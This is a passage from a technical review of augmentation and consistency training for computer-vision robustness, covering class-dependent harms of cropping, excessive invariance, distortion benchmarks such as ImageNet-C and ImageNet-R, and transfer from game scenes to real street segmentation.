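The gains were smaller for CLIP, the model pretrained on captioned images. Copy-paste raised its score on the camera traps from 43.5 to 45.5, and stain jitter raised its accuracy on the tumour slides from 96.0% to 97.1%. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller networks did with it, probably because its pretraining covered far more varied images.

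All these runs used plain augmentation training, so they compare alterations but do not test a consistency penalty. A penalty would probably make a poor choice of alterations more harmful. In the camera-trap runs, the program left between 10% and 50% of the photographs in their original setting, where habitat still predicts the species, so a model could still use habitat to some extent. A strong penalty on animals pasted into any habitat would require the same prediction in savanna and forest, so habitat would have no influence on the prediction.

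### A second animal in the photograph

Even a targeted augmentation can remove useful evidence about other classes. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* shows this by testing models on camera-trap photographs with a second animal added, where the correct label is still the original animal. The table compares the results at new cameras with those on the ordinary photographs. All the models trained on copy-paste images.

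| Penalty | Ordinary photographs | With a second animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 28.2 |
| KL divergence | 40.3 | 26.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 37.1 | 25.5 |
| Squared logit difference | 34.3 | 23.9 |
| Squared feature difference | 36.0 | 25.3 |
| True-class probability matching | 38.4 | 28.3 |
| True-class logit matching | 38.5 | 28.8 |
| Logit attribution matching | 41.2 | 29.8 |

The KL penalty raised the score by 3.8 points on the ordinary photographs but lowered it by 1.9 points on those with a second animal. Suppose a photograph shows an elephant with a small antelope behind it, and the model gives "elephant" a probability of 0.7 and "antelope" 0.3. Copy-paste moves only the elephant, so on the copy the model might give "elephant" 0.98. Both outputs are reasonable, but the difference between them increases the KL penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by responding less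 to antelopes, but then it will do worse on photographs in which an antelope is the main animal.

Logit attribution matching avoids this as long as the features that respond to antelopes have no weight for elephants. True-class probability matching gives less protection because probabilities sum to 1, so the elephant's probability rises when the antelope disappears.

The results with RandAugment support this explanation. Its rotations and colour changes usually leave the second animal in the picture, and the four penalties that compare all classes or features then lower performance by only 0.3 to 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 to 4.3 points with copy-paste. The researchers designed the test to expose this weakness, so it does not indicate how often the problem arises in practice, but ordinary street scenes and medical scans also often contain several relevant objects.

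However, label-specific penalties do not solve the habitat problem. If a program moves an elephant from savanna to forest, the habitat's contribution to the elephant logit changes, and logit attribution matching penalises that change. The developer still has to choose backgrounds that preserve the habitat.

### Classes that lose accuracy

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while making some classes much harder to recognise. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random cropping, which cuts out part of a photograph and enlarges it. The usual setting can keep as little as 8% of the photograph. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different minimum crop sizes and averaged 20 runs at each size. Strong cropping improved average accuracy, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and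 on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

The harm can carry over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the features of these networks and trained a new last layer to recognise 10,000 species of plants and animals. Accuracy on one species was 70% when the original training used no cropping and 30% when it did. A developer who downloads a pretrained network may therefore inherit this weakness without choosing the augmentation.

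Balestriero and colleagues attribute the effect to differences in how much of an object must be visible for a model to recognise it. Some classes remain recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others start to lose information when about half of it is missing. They therefore tried leaving the harmed classes uncropped, but accuracy on those classes still fell.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this remedy failed. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network learns to label close-ups of wheels as "car", so accuracy falls on the separate class "wheel". The remedy should therefore change how photographs of cars are cropped.

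They also found that much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels, which allow only one answer per photograph. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, although people can hardly tell the pictures apart. On the 50 worst-affected classes, strong cropping lowered accuracy by 5 points with the original labels but by only 1 point with improved labels that accept any plausible answer. With the improved labels, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy for barn spiders.

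Some harm remained. About 53% of the confusions affecting the most harmed classes involved similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard. Another 16% involved nearly identical classes, and 10% involved unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Kirichenko and colleagues then looked for the classes that networks wrongly predicted more often as cropping became stronger. For each, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of two errors: missing members of the class and wrongly assigning other images to it. The table gives accuracy with the original labels.

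| Cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all classes | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for all classes | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for harmed classes, strong for the rest | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjustment recovered nearly half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild cropping on the harmed classes, and accuracy on the other classes barely fell. The gain may be slightly overstated, since Kirichenko and colleagues seem to have chosen the crop strengths using the same images on which they measured accuracy. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped made accuracy on them much worse, presumably because the network then saw extreme close-ups only with the labels of other classes.

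*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends this research to augmentations that combine images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method based on a two-player game. It reports that, on five datasets, augmentation widened the accuracy gap between classes less with this method.

These studies measured the accuracy of models trained with plain augmentation and tested in familiar domains. A consistency penalty has the same weakness, because it pushes the model's output for a picture of a wheel towards its output for the whole car. As with the rare tumour subtype, the harm in a new domain depends on how common the affected classes are there.

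### Changes that do alter the label

In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer even though the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found this in networks without any consistency training and described it in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that can also run backwards, from outputs to image. Only some of its outputs serve as logits, and the classification ignores the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but received exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

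"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces this loss of needed information partly to the ordinary classification objective. Once a few features are enough to predict the training labels, that objective doesn't reward a network for using the others. The paper adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the outputs not used for classification, and trains the network to prevent that prediction. This moves information about the label into the logits.

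Training for stability can make excessive invariance worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested handwritten-digit classifiers that keep their predictions under any pixel change up to a set size. For each of 100 digits, they found a training image of a different digit that looked similar after small rotations and shifts, then changed the original to look more like it, within the size limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images.

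One of the classifiers came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy was at least 87% under changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof relies on the assumption that such changes never alter the correct label. But for 88% of the hand-altered digits, at least 70% of the people who labelled them agreed on a new label. The classifier's predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time, about the level of chance, because they stayed stable when the correct label changed.

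In another test, Tramèr and colleagues changed only about 26 pixels on average. Where people agreed that the digit had changed, an ordinary network gave the new answer 80% of the time, while five networks built for stability did so between 27% and 58% of the time. Training for stability under larger changes made this problem worse, but even training for changes of less than 0.1 made a network more likely than an ordinary one to miss a real change.

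Ordinary test accuracy can fail to reveal the problem, as a simplified version of their theoretical example shows. The sign of an input x₁ determines the label, and x₁ is always +0.5 or −0.5. A nuisance input x₂ is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 95% of the training data. The model's predictions must stay the same when each input changes by up to 0.99. Such a change can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, so a stable model has to rely on x₂. It scores 95% on test data like the training data, but about 50% in a new domain where x₂ is unrelated to the label. A model that used x₁ would score 100% in both domains but fail the stability requirement.

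No general measure of the size of a change to an image solves this problem. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch that are equally large by a standard pixel measure, though one is invisible noise and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. They also prove that finding a measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because a classifier could then copy the label of the nearest example.

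Tramèr and colleagues also cite evidence in the other direction, from a study which found that networks trained for stability are less likely to give nearly equal logits to images of different classes. This is compatible with their own results, which concern predicted classes under limited changes to the image. Their experiments also use digits and worst-case pixel changes, which only loosely resemble the changes caused by a new hospital or camera.

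In the example with x₁ and x₂, an augmentation that randomised x₂ would force the model to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar by rotating and shifting digits during stability training. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations and shifts, but networks trained to be stable under large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

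### Learning how much stability to require

Developers can also learn the augmentation from the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues mention several methods that do this, including Augerino and others that learn a separate policy for each class or input. These methods may prevent damage that is visible in the training domains. But Balestriero and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that an augmentation learned to maximise average performance may sacrifice a few classes. Training data from a few cameras also contain little evidence about which background features will be useful elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suggest learning targeted augmentations from the training domains as future work.

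A developer can instead require only partial consistency, for example with a small penalty weight or with the tolerance in model-based domain generalisation. The model can then depend on the background to some extent, but this does not determine which part of the background it uses. Training on the classification loss favours whatever best predicts the training labels, which could be the habitat or three trees that happen to stand where elephants pass. Choosing pairs that share a habitat distinguishes the two directly, but requires the developer to know that habitat matters.

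Whichever method developers choose, a low flip rate on label-preserving pairs cannot reveal excessive invariance, so they also need pairs in which the correct answer changes. The edited zebra photographs that DAIR can use in training are one example. Even a test set as small as the 50 hand-altered digits can be informative.

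## Transfer to untrained distortions and to natural photographs

The easiest way to build a new domain is to distort photographs with a program in ways absent from training. The labels carry over from the originals, and researchers know exactly what changed. Photographs from a new source are a harder test because they can differ from the training images in many ways at once, most of them undocumented.

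### Distortions kept out of training

Hendrycks and colleagues, who developed AugMix, cite two early experiments in which training on distorted images transferred poorly to untrained distortions. Vasiljevic and colleagues found in 2016 that networks trained on blurred images could fail on other kinds of blur, or on the same kind at a different setting. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training against one distortion often gave no protection against new ones, because networks tend to memorise properties of the distortion they were trained on.

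The usual test is now ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 distortions to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths each. The distortions include noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, and JPEG compression. When ImageNet-C appeared, modern networks misclassified about 22% of the original photographs and 64% of the distorted ones.

Papers usually report ImageNet-C results as a mean corruption error, which measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, just as the mean flip rate does for flips. If a network is wrong on 40% of the foggy images and AlexNet on 80%, the network's corruption error for fog is 50.

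AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. Training on artistically restyled photographs lowered it to 73.3, and the two methods together lowered it to 64.9. AugMix helped with all 15 distortions, but corruption error fell from 79 to 58 for contrast and only from 65 to 58 for brightness. On the smaller CIFAR-10-C images, AugMix lowered the average error of four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5%. Cutout and CutMix, two augmentations that remove or replace part of each image, made the same networks slightly more accurate on clean images and slightly less accurate on distorted ones.

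Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from AugMix's list of operations, and used no noise or blur, to keep the test distortions out of training. It is therefore a little odd that contrast showed the largest gain, followed by motion blur.

### Measuring how close an augmentation comes to a distortion

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected that training images can reproduce the effect of a distortion even when it is excluded from the training operations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic operation, and tested them on motion blur. They applied no blur to the training images, yet geometric operations helped a great deal, while colour operations did not help at all. This is probably because the program, like AugMix, overlaid several altered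 copies of each image, and a few slightly shifted copies of a car look much like a moving car when overlaid.

Mintun and colleagues turned this resemblance into a number:

1. They trained a network with only the default augmentation and used its last hidden layer as the features, f̂.
2. They described each transformation t by the average change it makes to the features of a fixed set of images, f(t) = average of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].
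3. They drew 100,000 random alterations from an augmentation scheme and found the one closest to the test distortion.

The distance to that closest alteration is the minimal sample distance:

MSD = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where a runs over the sampled alterations and c over random instances of the distortion.

The minimum distance matters because a broad scheme can produce alterations close to many distortions even when its centre is close to none. Suppose there are two features, the distortion lies at (4, 0), and a scheme produces alterations at (4, 1), (0, 0) and (−4, −1). The scheme's centre, (0, 0), is four units from the distortion, but its nearest alteration is one unit away.

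Networks seem to need only one training alteration that is close to the test distortion. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy.

The main experiment used every possible subset of nine common operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gives 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. A network was trained with each scheme, and its error on CIFAR-10-C was compared with the scheme's minimal sample distance. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions, and reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Brightness may be a poor fit for the measure because it varies so much from one image to the next. Correlations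 were similar when a second network supplied the features.

The correlation across schemes is not conclusive, because schemes with more operations tend to have smaller distances and may also help for other reasons. In a more direct test, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C distortions, and trained on fixed subsets. Matching the full method took about 1,000 randomly chosen alterations but only about 100 of the closest ones, and accuracy with the closest ones ended up about one point higher than with the full method. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points.

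### A benchmark of dissimilar distortions

If resemblance produces the gains, they should shrink on distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new distortions and used a program to assemble 100,000 candidate sets of ten, each about as hard for an ordinary network as ImageNet-C. From these they chose the ten distortions that added most to the distance from ImageNet-C. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, and ripples like light refracted through water. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed.

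The table gives plain error rates, in percent, for ResNet-50 networks. The last two columns show how much lower each method's error is than that of ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Restyled photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
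| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method kept only part of its advantage. AugMix kept about 60% of its gain, and its combination with DeepAugment kept 55%. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random squares of an image, kept only an eighth. It had done as well as AugMix on the original benchmark, where several of the distortions are kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose 4.9 points, from 11.1% on the old distortions to 16.0% on the new ones (one table in the paper misprints the difference as 5.9), while the error of ordinary training barely changed.

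Five other robust models, which do not rely mainly on augmentation, showed no such pattern, which suggests that the new benchmark is not simply harder for any good network. A vision transformer's error, for example, fell from 44.5% to 41.1% on the new benchmark.

The averages also include very different results for individual distortions. AugMix cut the error on one new kind of random noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on dark sparkles only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Mintun and colleagues concede that the noise resembles one of ImageNet-C's distortions and that their measure may have failed there. When the noise and the checkerboards are left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are almost level with ordinary training, and AugMix's gain is about three points. Most of the gain from restyled photographs disappeared too, although that gain is harder to explain by resemblance because the images do not look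 like any of the distortions in either benchmark.

The comparison did not include AugMix trained without its consistency penalty. The penalty contributed 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C, but it is unknown whether that gain carries over to unfamiliar distortions.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting distortions as researchers split data, using one set to develop a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. The benchmark has only 15 distortions and a typical augmentation scheme has about ten operations, so a method can easily suit the benchmark by luck or through gradual tuning.

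### Newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. The natural test sets were ImageNetV2, a second collection of ImageNet-style photographs; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; frames from two video collections; and ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They computed each model's effective robustness on the artificial and the natural tests, then correlated the two across the models that had some special training or extra data.

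Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to the artificial distortions and −0.05 with effective robustness to worst-case pixel changes. For the artificial distortions, the correlation was 0.06 on ObjectNet and 0.02 on ImageNet-A.

The video frames were an exception, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.65. But robustness to worst-case pixel changes correlated even more strongly, up to 0.84, with accuracy on the worst of several neighbouring frames. A group of adversarially trained networks may therefore account for much of the pattern. On one of the video collections, those networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on the shifted test.

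Robustness to some single distortions predicted natural robustness better than the average did. In one version of the test, robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, but training on brightness changes did not make models noticeably more robust there. A network trained on changes in colour saturation is another example of correlation without causation. Saturated colours lowered its accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but switching to the worst neighbouring video frame still lowered it by 18 points, compared with 19.

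The individual correlations also depend on small technical choices. For one type of blur, the correlation with ObjectNet was −0.04 when the program blurred the images in memory and 0.39 when it used versions saved as files. A developer who used such a list to choose a distortion as a stand-in for real-world conditions could easily be misled by an artefact of these choices.

Training on more data was the only measure that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the improvement was small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, was no more robust than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

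### Paintings, blur and shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) disputes the conclusion that robustness to artificial distortions does not transfer to natural shifts, and introduces four datasets to test it. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The second dataset contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. The third contains shopfronts from Google StreetView, with training images from North America and one of the test sets from France. The fourth contains images of clothing that vary in item size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item is hidden.

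"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced DeepAugment, which passes a photograph through an image-compression or image-sharpening network whose weights and internal signals have been randomly damaged. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures. A network with entirely random weights worked about as well as the damaged ones.

The first three columns of the table show error rates in percent, where lower is better, and the clothing column shows a precision score, where higher is better.

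| Training | Renditions | Blurry photographs | French shopfronts | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 51.7 | – | – |

The combined method reduced error on the renditions by 10.7 percentage points. Better ordinary accuracy cannot explain this, because error on normal photographs of the same 200 classes rose from 7.9% to 8.0%. Error on the blurry photographs fell by 7 points.

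The results for shopfronts and clothing look quite different. Error on shopfronts roughly doubled between North America and France regardless of the training method, and three of the four augmentations tested there made it worse. French shops differ in their architecture and storefront design, which no colour or texture operation imitates. On clothing, AugMix raised the score under shift by 2.2 points, but it also raised the in-domain score by 2.8, so the in-domain improvement could account for the whole gain.

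DeepAugment has no consistency penalty, and the study did not compare AugMix with and without one, so these results are stronger evidence about the effect of altered images than about the effect of consistency.

### Does similarity settle the dispute?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. If robustness transfers only between similar changes, a study's result will depend on which artificial and natural shifts it compares. They did not test this on natural photographs, and their distance measure could not be applied to them unchanged, because it compares an image's features before and after a change, and a new photograph has no earlier version to compare.

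However, Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison, which allows a rough check of whether the two groups disagreed because they measured robustness differently. The networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment provided none on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The results differ between datasets even under a single measure, which largely rules out that explanation.

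It also changes as Mintun and colleagues would expect. Renditions differ from photographs mainly in texture and colour, which DeepAugment and AugMix scramble. ImageNetV2 contains photographs of the same general kind as ImageNet, so there is no obvious change for an augmentation to imitate. Results from Deng and colleagues show a slight difference in the same direction. Across their 150 models, stability under the removal of colour correlated with accuracy at 0.94 on ImageNet-R, 0.90 on the standard test set and 0.87 on a version of ImageNetV2.

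Blur allows the closest comparison because the artificial and natural shifts have the same name. Across the ten networks that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested, error on artificial blur and error on real blurry photographs have a rank correlation of about 0.94. Artificial blur was therefore a good guide to which network would do better on real blur, but a poor guide to how much better. The combined augmentation lowered error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur.

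Adversarial training fits this pattern less well. It makes tiny changes to each pixel, which look nothing like a woodcut, yet Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart. That network also had layers for removing noise. In the other study, a different adversarially trained network had 68.6% error on the renditions, which was worse than ordinary training. Perhaps some of these networks learn to ignore fine texture, which would help with drawings even if the training images don't resemble them.

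On balance, similarity explains most of the pattern, but it is too easy to judge once the results are known. A reader who has seen the accuracies can decide that paintings resemble DeepAugment's images and shopfronts do not. A fair test would rank natural shifts by their distance from the augmented images before measuring accuracy.

### Specialised algorithms against well-tuned ordinary training

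ImageNet models usually learn from one large source, whereas researchers in domain generalisation more often train on several labelled domains and test on another. Ordinary training proved hard to beat there too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven multi-domain datasets and nine algorithms, including ordinary training. Earlier results were hard to compare because papers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. When all the algorithms were implemented carefully and tested under the same conditions, ordinary training achieved state-of-the-art performance on all the datasets.

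Much of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's argument concerns how researchers choose settings such as the weight of a penalty. Researchers can choose them by accuracy on new examples from the training domains, or on one training domain held out from training. They can also use accuracy on the test domain, but this overstates the performance of any method with many settings to try and is impossible in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider an algorithm incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. By that standard, several results for consistency methods deserve less weight. For example, the best settings for random convolutions were chosen using the same digit collections used for testing.

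The testbed's results apply only to the algorithms it included, so they do not show that a penalty on well-chosen pairs is useless. They do mean that a new method needs stronger evidence, because part of its reported gain may come from some other improvement in training. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, for example, gained far more from averaging the network's weights than from their rule for rejecting augmentations.

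*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a reason why penalties often disappoint. The error in a new domain is the error in the training domains plus the gap between the two. Most methods minimise the sum of the training loss and a penalty meant to shrink the gap. If the training error is 2% and the gap is 10 points, the error in the new domain is 12%. A penalty that narrows the gap to 7 points but raises the training error to 6% would increase the error in the new domain to 13%.

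The paper's remedy is to minimise the penalty only among models with the lowest achievable training loss. Applied to consistency, this would mean choosing the most consistent model among those that fit the training labels equally well. A model can become consistent this way without losing training accuracy when the alterations preserve the label and the data leave several such models to choose from, as with the cows and camels. The remedy would do little when a shortcut fits the training labels best, as with the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does. A model then has to lose some training accuracy to become consistent.

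### When the "unseen" style is in the training data

ImageNet-R is a new domain only for a network that has not trained on drawings and toys. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings, so it is fair to assume this of networks trained on ImageNet alone, but not of networks pretrained on the web.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-R might not be a distribution shift for a large network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, because Instagram contains many artistic renditions and they could not inspect the images. The network's error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same design without that pretraining and 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix. The number of images is unlikely to explain the improvement, since pretraining a smaller network on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many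 labelled images lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

The augmented network did better on the artificial distortions of ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 44.5 against 51.7 for the pretrained Instagram network. This reversed the order found on images people post online, where the Instagram network did better by a wide margin.

Still, pretraining provides more than exposure to the test. In the comparison by Mintun and colleagues, the Instagram network had 38.1% error on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, so it kept nearly all its advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 when the distortions changed. But the two networks also differ in size and design, and the billion pretraining pictures, many filtered or edited, may include something like the new distortions as well.

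The same doubt applies to other web-trained models, such as CLIP. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed to be out of distribution for web-scale vision models and also reports a study with human participants. Such a benchmark may not stay out of distribution for long, since published images can end up in later training data.

A model that has already seen many paintings is well suited to a developer who wants to classify them. But a high score on ImageNet-R does not show that the model will work on a domain absent from the web, such as images from a new hospital scanner. Pretraining also leaves less for augmentation to add, as Gao and colleagues found when they used CLIP on the camera-trap images.

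### Objects on new backgrounds

A program can closely imitate a natural change of background by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, tested this on three tasks. Waterbirds has two classes, and in training the waterbirds always appear by water and the landbirds on land. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, and its test set includes combinations of breed and setting that never occur in training. ImageNet-BG contains ImageNet objects with replaced backgrounds.

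For every training image, they added a copy with the object on a background from another class. They also tried a modified loss, described below. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the shifted test images.

| Training | Waterbirds | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 | 81.5 |
| Mixed backgrounds | 90.6 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 43.0 |
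| Modified loss | 73.3 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 87.5 |
| Both | 92.6 | 73.8 | 94.4 | 77.0 |

Mixing more than doubled accuracy on Waterbirds. On the other tasks it did worse than no augmentation, and on the hard version of Spawrious it lost nearly half the accuracy. Setpal and Liu point out that the mixed images reproduce the test conditions on Waterbirds, but on the larger tasks they give too weak a signal to suppress the background.

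A simple calculation shows why the number of classes might matter. Suppose there are K equally common classes, each with its own kind of background, and every original image gets one copy on a random background from another class. Half the training images with a given background are then originals from the class that belongs there, and the other half are copies spread over the other K − 1 classes. With two classes, each accounts for half the images on any background, so the background doesn't help predict the class. With four, the class that belongs there still accounts for 50% of the images and each of the others for about 17%. With a thousand, the figures are 50% and 0.05%, so the background remains a strong predictor of the class.

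This would explain why mixing helps less when there are more classes, but not why it hurts. Visible edges around the pasted objects could be one cause, but the study did not test for that or try a consistency penalty on the pairs. Such a penalty should be most useful when a clue like these edges remains in the images, as it was in the coloured-digit test of Huang and colleagues.

In many convolutional networks, the difference between two classes' logits is a sum of contributions from separate image patches. The modified loss uses this sum and requires no altered copies. A program first marks which patches belong to the object. The loss treats contributions from those patches as usual, but counts every background contribution as if it favoured the wrong class, even when it favours the right one.

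If the object contributes 2 to the margin in favour of the right class and the background contributes 1, the ordinary loss for two classes is log(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05, and the modified loss is log(1 + e⁻²⁺¹), or 0.31. If the background contributed nothing, both losses would be 0.13. The modified loss therefore rewards the network for ignoring a helpful background, which ordinary training rewards it for using.

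This loss improved accuracy on all the shifted tests in the table. It lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 81.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by about four points on ordinary Waterbirds images. It still worked when Setpal and Liu deliberately shifted and rescaled the object masks, but most of the gain on hard Spawrious and ImageNet-BG disappeared. It does not extend naturally to vision transformers, whose attention layers mix information from different patches.

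## Transfer to real roads, hospitals and laboratory measurements

Consistency training can be tested on real data from driving, medicine and enzyme chemistry. How strongly a good score supports the method depends on whether the real shift resembled the simulated one, how much the consistency penalty improved the score beyond training on the altered data alone, and whether the gain remained when developers started from a stronger pretrained model.

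### From a computer game to real streets

A self-driving car needs semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, pavement or bicycle to every pixel. Labelling one street photograph this way can take a person more than an hour and a half (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *Style-Hallucinated Dual Consistency Learning for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*). A computer game can supply the labels automatically, so researchers often train on GTA, a set of 24,966 labelled game scenes. They then test on real street images from Cityscapes (European cities), BDD100K (dashboard cameras) and Mapillary (worldwide).

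The usual score is the mean intersection over union, averaged over 19 classes. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them does. If a bus covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 pixels as bus, 60 of them correctly, the class scores 60/120, or 50%. *PASTA* (Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard network scored 73.5 on the game's own images and 29.0 on Cityscapes.

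The restyling method of Yue and colleagues, called domain randomisation with pyramid consistency, works as follows:

1. The researchers choose 15 groups of real photographs, mostly ImageNet categories such as ambulances, tennis balls and sharks. An image-to-image network redraws every game scene in the look of each group.
2. The segmentation network learns from the original scene and its 15 copies, which all share one set of pixel labels.
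3. At each of the network's last five layers, the program divides the feature map into grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 cells and averages the features in each cell. This gives 85 averages per channel.
4. It takes the mean of these averages over all 16 versions and penalises each version's distance from that mean.

The penalty for one scene is

R = Σ_k Σ_l λ_l · |P_l(x_k) − P̄_l|

where k runs over the versions and l over the layers, P_l is the list of averages at layer l, P̄_l is its mean over the versions, and the weights λ_l lie between 0.2 and 1.

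The averaging makes the penalty less strict. If restyling moves a response to the neighbouring position, features of (0, 1) become (1, 0). The two differ by a total of 2 when compared position by position, but both average 0.5. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty on the unpooled features did not work well, probably because some styles are harder to fit than others.

Restyling does not simulate a different camera, so training includes a second penalty for differences in scale. The program enlarges a random crop to full size, imitating a camera with a different focal length, and compares the crop's pooled features with those of the same region in the full image.

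A VGG-16 network averaged 27.0 on the three real datasets after ordinary training, 32.1 after training on restyled scenes, and 33.3 when both penalties were added. Restyling therefore produced 5.1 of the 6.3 points gained, and the penalties produced the other 1.2. The full method also gained 6.3 points with ResNet-50 (from 28.3 to 34.6) and gained 9.9 with the larger ResNet-101 (from 29.9 to 39.8), but the researchers measured the effects of restyling and the penalties separately only for VGG-16.

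The researchers selected each model using 500 labelled images from a real dataset other than the test set, so the method used some real street labels. Selecting with Cityscapes images instead raised the model's Cityscapes score from 36.1 to 38.6, a gain of 2.5 points, compared with the 1.5 points the penalties had added there.

### Invented styles, frequency noise and paintings

Zhao and colleagues used no outside photographs. Like MixStyle, they describe a style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel after the network's first layer. Mixing the styles of random scenes mostly produces more daytime styles, because most of the game takes place by day. They therefore first pick a set of styles as far apart as possible, then blend these in random proportions.

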